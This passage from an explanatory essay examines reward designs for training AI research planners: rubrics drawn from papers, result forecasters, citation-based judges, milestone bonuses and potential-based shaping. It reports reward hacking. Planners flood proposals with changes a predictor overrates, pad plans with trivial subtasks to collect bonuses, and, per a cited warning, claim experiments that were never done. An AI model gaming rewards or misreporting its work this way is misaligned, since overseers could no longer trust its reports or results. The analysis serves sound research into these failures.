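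Both projects assume that a published paper shows what a good plan for its goal must contain. The documentation example gives some reason to doubt this. One criterion required the system to stop revising the documentation when successive versions became very similar, as the paper's system did. The trained planner instead proposed adopting a revision only if it raised the success rate by more than 5%, with statistical significance, in a trial on live requests. Under that rule, changes should become rare once revisions stop helping. All three judges marked the criterion as unmet, and two objected that the plan didn't compare successive versions.

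The judges' objection was reasonable, since the trained planner's system would keep testing revisions forever, which takes computation. But the grading instructions allow a plan to differ from the reference solution if its choices are valid, and the judges objected at least partly because the plan differed. PaperGym's grader is even stricter, giving credit only for work at least as good as the reference answer.

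On the same goal, GPT-5-Thinking's plan met fewer criteria than the trained planner's, although GPT-5-Thinking had the highest average of all the models tested. A single goal may therefore be weak evidence of which planner is better. On a validation set, Claude judged that the reference solutions met only 24.1% of the criteria, even though the solutions and criteria came from the same papers. This shows that an account of a successful method can fail most of a rubric drawn from the same paper. It isn't evidence that the original research was bad, because Goel and colleagues attribute the low score to vague summaries by Llama.

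Rubrics drawn from two good papers can also conflict, so the same plan could score well on one and badly on the other. A rubric based on Shukor and colleagues' work on data mixes would probably require small runs at several model sizes and a formula fitted to the results. One based on *DataDecide* might favor ranking the options at a single size.

The experts in the human study thought that 84% of the criteria were at least likely to be necessary for a good plan. A good plan could therefore skip about one or two criteria in ten. Plans for the same goal may differ by only a criterion or two, so these optional criteria could determine which plan GRPO reinforces.

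But this kind of unfairness should partly average out. The planner isn't shown the rubric, so it can't learn which choice a particular team made. Over thousands of papers, it can learn only what tends to earn credit, such as including a control or comparing a method with simpler ones. One team's unusual choice adds noise to the reward but doesn't push the planner in a consistent direction.

A test by Wang and colleagues suggests that the paper's own solution may matter less than one would expect. They trained the smallest model by self-distillation with different sets of criteria. On the benchmark for new methods, it scored 10.8 before training, 12.3 with criteria written from the question and the paper's solution, 13.2 with criteria written from the question alone, and 14.2 with a selection from both sets. The differences are small and come from a single model, but the criteria written by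 a language model that had never seen the solution were at least as useful for training as those written with it.

Papers rarely record abandoned plans or how the team divided the work. A rubric drawn from the method section therefore can't reward a planner for giving two dependent choices to the same executor, or for running a cheap pilot first because it might end the project. In PaperGym, 64% of the criteria concern the method and 36% the experiments, and neither category covers who does what or how much to spend on each part. Training on more papers will still teach the planner little about these decisions, because most papers leave out the same information.

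Papers also describe the final version of a method. Researchers often add a safeguard, such as a rule for when to stop, only after an early version has gone wrong. A rubric that includes these safeguards rewards a planner for having them all in place from the start. That could encourage the elaborate plans that experts found less feasible, and the planner gets no practice in changing a plan when results come in. Falck and colleagues also took their rubrics from papers, but they rewarded Faraday for a completed replication, so splitting the work poorly could at least lower the score by producing worse results.

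A lab could write better criteria from its own records if those records include failed projects. For example, if a past data-mix project wasted a month because nobody had decided what would count as a bad pilot result, the rubric for the next such project could require the plan to specify which pilot result would end it.

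## Rewarding plans by predicted results, citations or finished milestones

The experts who preferred rubric-trained plans were guessing how well those plans would work. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested such guesses by having researchers carry out ideas. They used 19 ideas from human experts and 24 from an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. All the ideas were for new ways of prompting language models, and expert reviewers had scored them before anyone carried them out. Each of 43 researchers received a random idea from the topics they preferred, without knowing whether a person or the agent had written it. The researchers had three months to carry out the idea and write a short paper, and they spent 103 hours on average. Another 58 experts then scored the papers and code, also without knowing where the ideas came from.

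| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on every measure before execution and lower on every measure afterwards. With only 43 projects, the differences afterwards could be due to chance, but the AI ideas' scores clearly fell further than the human ideas' scores. Within each group, most early scores correlated only weakly with the later ones, and the AI ideas rated most exciting before execution tended to be rated less exciting than the others afterwards.

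Poor budgeting explains a small part of the drop. The AI ideas often called for large studies with native speakers or other human judges, and in six projects the researchers had to replace these with automatic scoring. One reviewer had singled out such a study as a possible major contribution, so a planner trained on reviewers' first impressions could learn to propose experiments that nobody can afford. But the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores when Si, Hashimoto and Yang left out those six projects. A bigger reason may be that reviewers often assumed that an unexecuted idea would work.

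Models have improved a lot since Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but later studies still find a gap. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared proposals from AI agents with papers published in 2026. In blind review, the proposals scored 20 points lower on expected success but only four points lower on presentation. Expected success is still an opinion, and reviewers identified 86% of the proposals as AI-generated, so the review was only partly blind. Results from implementing ideas are more encouraging, at least for the best of many ideas. In the study of execution rewards, Si and colleagues also had GPT-5 implement 50 post-training ideas from an open model, Qwen3-235B. The best reached 50.2%, compared with 48.0% for the unmodified program.

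### Forecasting which idea will work

A lab could train a model to predict experimental results, aiming to score plans better than reviewers' impressions do without waiting for the experiments. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of ideas from conference papers that had tested both on the same benchmarks. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs to read descriptions of the two ideas, with the results removed, and predict which one won on more benchmarks. They gave it a tool for finding related papers and tested it on 1,585 pairs in which at least one idea was newer than the model's knowledge cutoff.

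The trained system was right 77% of the time. A prediction counted only if the model chose the same idea when the two appeared in the opposite order. Without the training, GPT-4.1 scored about 51%, even with the search tool.

Wen and colleagues also compared the system with 25 experts on 45 pairs about language models. Five experts judged each pair, and their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), while the system was right on 29 (64.4%). Counting only the most accurate expert on each topic raises the experts' score to 27, but those experts can only be identified after the results are known. The experts spent about nine minutes on each prediction and might have done better with more time, but the result still suggests that their first impressions are a low standard to beat.

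The evidence is weaker for unpublished ideas. Wen and colleagues paired 33 new ideas, about half of them written by an AI agent, with standard methods. Researchers had spent about 100 hours implementing each idea. The system picked the winner in 21 of the 33 pairs (63.6%), and random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) report that their model, with only eight billion parameters, scored 77.1% on their own test, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. On the pairs that Wen and colleagues collected, their best version scored 67.5%. They also used reinforcement learning to train versions that explain their predictions, but accurate predictions did not always come with sensible explanations. One version stopped reasoning partway through training,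 and another sometimes preferred an idea for being "more recent" when neither description contained a date, so a planner couldn't learn much from their criticism.

Predicted scores can also be used to estimate how much better one idea is than another. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five models to predict how 269 changes to machine learning programs would affect their scores. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right for 82% of changes, and its predictions had an R² of 0.49 with the real results (0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). Under a simple statistical model, choosing the idea it ranks highest would achieve √0.49, or 70%, of the gain from choosing the best one. However, its R² ranged from 0.39 to 0.94 across tasks, and all five models underestimated large effects.

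### Training a planner against a forecast

Nobody wrote the ideas in these tests to score well with the predictor. A planner in training will write more of whatever the predictor overrates. To look for such weaknesses, Wen and colleagues sorted their test pairs by 289 features, such as how mathematical an idea was. The predictor was right 81% of the time on average when the winning idea had more of the feature, and 68.5% of the time when it didn't. It somewhat tended to favor complex or specialized ideas. Those errors hardly matter when the predictor ranks a fixed list, but they could teach a planner to write needlessly complicated plans.

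In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) directly tested what happens when a model trains against a predictor. They trained a 27-billion-parameter model to propose changes to how small language models are built and trained. The reward came mainly from GPT-6 Sol, which read the results of 100 real experiments and predicted how much each proposal would help.

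At first, the predictor ranked two proposals correctly 72% of the time. After 128 training steps, this had fallen to 37%, worse than guessing, because the proposals it overrated had become common. For example, it predicted that one optimizer change would help a family of models that the change harmed. By step 64, that change made up 79% of the proposals for that family, up from 30%.

Lin and colleagues updated a second predictor three times during the main run by carrying out some of the proposals it then rated highest and adding the real results to its records. After the first update, the harmful optimizer change fell to 8% of proposals. The predictor was still right 61% of the time at step 128 of the longer run, which included a fourth update. The table shows the average improvement from proposals for new tasks after 96 steps, in thousandths of a bit per byte of text.

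| Source of the proposals | Average improvement |
|---|---|
| The model before training | −7.9 |
| GPT-6 Sol, shown 300 experiments | 6.2 |
| Trained against a predictor with 200 fixed experiments | 14.8 |
| Trained with 100 fixed experiments and 100 of its own top-rated proposals | 17.1 |
| Trained with 100 fixed experiments and 100 of its own proposals chosen at random | 10.8 |

Even a fixed predictor can therefore be useful if it starts with enough experiments and training stops in time. The choice of experiments also matters, since results for proposals the predictor had most likely overrated helped more than results for random proposals.

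Lin and colleagues estimate that a typical training run with 25,600 real experiments, each using 45 GPU-hours, would cost over $16 million. Their 200 experiments and all the predictions cost about $40,000.

Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, found a similar benefit from mixing real and predicted results. They trained agents on data science competitions, using an untrained copy of the same model to predict results. On new competitions, their nine-billion-parameter agent beat 9.6% of the leaderboard before training, 16.1% after training on predictions alone and 18.8% after training on real results alone. It beat 21.6% after training on predictions that were corrected using real results, which they got by running the programs in about a tenth of the GRPO groups. This mixed training took 349 GPU-hours, compared with 1,174 for training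 entirely on real results.

The correction includes a curve that converts each predicted score into a likely real one. If the predictor wrongly scores one plan above another, the curve can shrink the gap to zero but can't reverse the order, because it never slopes downwards. For the predictor that was right only 37% of the time, the curve could have weakened the misleading rewards but not corrected them.

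Research planning could benefit even more, because much of the difficulty is waiting for projects to finish. If a lab already had records of 100 month-long projects, it could run three rounds of new projects, with all the projects in a round running at the same time, and add only three months of waiting. Training entirely on real results could take decades.

But these studies compare ideas, programs or changes to a training recipe, while the predictor would need evidence comparing different ways of splitting the same project. Their results also depend less on who does the work than a long project's results would. When Bansal and colleagues had two models implement the same ideas, 58 of 66 had nearly the same effect with both. In a long project, execution may matter much more than the plan. If the plan explains only 6% of the variance in results, as in the earlier example, one real result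 would do little to correct the predictor's estimate of a plan's value.

A lab can also use a predictor only to choose which experiments to run, and base the rewards on the real results. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that works this way, though the team didn't use it for training. The agent reached good solutions six times as fast as agents that ran everything, and its final results were 6% better. A wrong prediction wouldn't directly reward a bad idea, though it could still waste a run or lead the lab to discard a good idea.

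### Learning from citations

Citations are a public record of the scientific community's judgments of research, and they are free to collect. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses them as a reward in a method called Reinforcement Learning from Community Feedback. The team formed 720,341 pairs of papers, each from the same field and year, in which one paper had significantly more citations. A model called Scientific Judge receives both titles and abstracts, then generates reasoning and predicts which paper has more citations. GRPO training gives it a reward of 1 for a correct prediction and 0 otherwise.

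The most accurate version of Scientific Judge, with 30 billion parameters, was right 82.7% of the time, up from 69.7% before training and slightly ahead of GPT-5.4 at 81.6%. It did just as well on papers published after its training period. A version trained only on computer science papers also improved in mathematics and physics.

Tong and colleagues then used a four-billion-parameter judge to train a second model, Scientific Thinker, which reads the title and abstract of a recent paper and proposes a follow-up idea. During training, it writes a group of ideas for each paper, the judge compares every pair, and each idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. With eight ideas, the judge makes 28 comparisons, and an idea that wins five of its seven gets a reward of 5/7. Because the ideas are scored against each other, their rewards nearly always differ, which lets GRPO learn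 from them even if every idea is bad. But the average reward in a group is always one half, so it can't show whether the ideas are improving overall.

To measure that, Tong and colleagues had three strong language models compare the 30-billion-parameter Thinker's ideas with those of the untrained model. The Thinker's ideas won 81.5% of the comparisons. When the reward came from a judge that had never trained on citations, the resulting ideas still won 73.0%, so most of the gain above an even 50% didn't require citation data. Nobody carried out the ideas, and the ideation-execution study shows that ratings can change a lot when someone does.

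Citations also depend on things other than the quality of a plan. Suppose two teams break down their data-mix projects in the same sensible way, one for English web text and the other for Icelandic. The English paper will probably get more citations because more people work on English. A paper from a famous lab will also reach more readers than an equally good one from an unknown group. A well-planned project that finds no improvement may never produce a paper to cite.

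In an example from Tong and colleagues, the judge used the topic in this way. It correctly predicted that a paper on a training algorithm would get more citations than one on generating training data, partly on the grounds that the algorithm would stay useful for longer. This reasonable forecast has nothing to do with how either team organized its work, which the title and abstract hardly describe.

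Tong and colleagues tested whether the judge had learned only which authors and subjects are popular. It had learned more than that, because training still raised accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points when they compared papers linked to the same faculty member or papers on closely matched topics. But the judge also got better at predicting which papers attract attention online, from 78.1% to 86.3%, so some of what it learned may be about visibility. The researchers acknowledge that their controls can't remove every bias in citations.

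A planner with a fixed goal can't choose a more popular topic, and GRPO would cancel any bonus that all its plans receive for their shared topic. The judge would then have to rank the plans by their remaining differences, which in a short summary may be mostly differences in presentation. *TIGER* (2026), which trains models on individual researchers' preferences, warns that a model may earn high rewards for polished descriptions, repackaged literature or false claims of completed experiments. Citations could help a lab choose a research question, but they are a poor guide to how to split up the project.

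### Bonuses for finished milestones

Finished subtasks are more directly connected to a plan than citations are, and they occur throughout the project. Suppose a planner earns 1 if the project succeeds and 0 if it fails, plus 0.1 for each subtask that an executor finishes. One plan has 20 trivial subtasks, such as creating a folder or listing the files, and the project fails. Another has four substantial subtasks, and the project succeeds.

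| | 20 trivial subtasks, project fails | Four subtasks, project succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | 0 | 1 |
| Milestone bonuses | 20 × 0.1 = 2.0 | 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 |
| Total | 2.0 | 1.4 |

Training would favor the plan that failed. The planner also writes the completion tests, so it can always add easy subtasks.

Researchers met this problem long before language models. *ELLA* (2021) recalls a simulated cyclist that learned to ride in circles around its goal because it kept getting a bonus for progress. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes a similar failure in a boat-racing game, where the agent kept circling a small area to collect the same items and never finished the race. Rewarding each milestone only once prevents this repetition, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that a one-time bonus can still change which course of action brings the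 most reward.

A lab could instead reward the share of subtasks finished, so that adding more of them doesn't help. With a weight of 0.1, the failed plan would receive 0.1 and the successful one 1.1. But when every project in a GRPO group fails, this bonus may be the only difference between their rewards, so training would still favor trivial subtasks. Moonshot AI phased out a similar bonus during Kimi K2.5's training, but a planner most needs the extra feedback early on, when most projects fail.

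### A bonus that leaves the best plan unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids the problem. The state, s, is everything about the project so far, including the plan and any results. A function Φ, called the potential, gives each state a number. When a step takes the project from state s to state s′, the learner receives an added reward of

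γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 by which the learner multiplies rewards for each step of delay. A step that raises the potential usually earns a bonus, and one that lowers it incurs a penalty.

To see why this leaves the best policy unchanged, add up the bonuses over a project with three steps, discounting the later ones:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

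The potentials of the intermediate states cancel, however many steps there are. If every final state has potential 0, the sum is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the project started. Every plan for that project therefore has the same amount added to its total, so the best plan stays the best. Ng and his colleagues also proved that no other form of added reward, apart from rescaling the original reward, can guarantee this without further assumptions about the task.

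In the example, let Φ be 0.1 times the number of finished subtasks, with no discounting (γ = 1). The planner still receives 0.1 as each subtask finishes. But when it submits the project, the potential drops to 0, which subtracts all the reward it received for subtasks. The failed plan loses 2.0 and ends with a total of 0, while the successful one loses 0.4 and ends with 1.

Potential-based bonuses have no effect in basic GRPO, because they add the same constant to every rollout's outcome reward and GRPO subtracts the group's mean from each total. They can help only if the algorithm assigns credit step by step.

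If step-by-step credit gives each step only its own reward, the 20 trivial subtasks keep their bonuses, and the whole penalty of 2.0 falls on submitting the project. To prevent this, each step's credit has to include the rewards that come after it. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) gives a minimal example with two tokens, where the potential goes from 0 to 1 and back to 0. The bonuses of +1 and −1 add up to zero, but if each token gets only its own bonus, training still pushes the two tokens in opposite directions.

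*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports a more damaging case. Its version of GRPO compared each step's reward with those of up to 200 other steps from the same group. Some steps received advantages with magnitudes of 5 to 9, whereas comparing whole rollouts in groups of four can't give an advantage above about 1.7. The bonuses could add only a limited amount to each rollout's total, but they came to dominate the updates and training collapsed.

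### Why a useful potential has to estimate the plan's value

The theorem holds for any Φ, including a useless one. If Φ counts finished subtasks, it equals 0 just after the planner writes its plan, whether the plan is sound or poor, so it provides no feedback on the plan itself.

Suppose instead that Φ is the project's true chance of success if everyone makes the best decisions from then on. As in the earlier example, a sound split succeeds 60% of the time and a poor one 40%. Before the planner writes anything, Φ is 0.6, because the planner could still choose the sound split. If it chooses the sound split, Φ stays at 0.6 and the bonus is 0. If it chooses the poor split, Φ falls to 0.4 and the planner receives a bonus of −0.2 within minutes, even if the project takes months.

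But whoever supplied this Φ already knew which split was better and by how much, which is what the lab hoped to learn from the training. To learn this from results alone, the lab would need about 50 finished projects for each split before a difference of 20 percentage points exceeded two standard errors. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that, for several common algorithms, a learner that receives these bonuses makes the same updates as one that receives no bonuses but starts with Φ added to its estimates of future reward. Φ is therefore an initial guess at the value of each state, and how much it helps depends largely on how accurate that guess is.

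*A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that nobody knows the true potentials in complex tasks, so developers often use learned estimates and accept weaker guarantees. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) proposes taking Φ from a language model while keeping the form the theorem requires. A bad estimate from the model then can't change which plan is best, but it can still slow learning, which matters a great deal for a planner that will see the results of only a few hundred projects.

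A model that predicts research results could also supply Φ. The planner would then lose any undeserved bonus when the project ends, so it would gain nothing overall from the predictor's mistakes, but the lab would have to carry out every project to the end. Using the prediction in place of the real result saves the lab that work, but it lets the planner earn reward from the predictor's mistakes, as happened in the experiment by Lin and colleagues.
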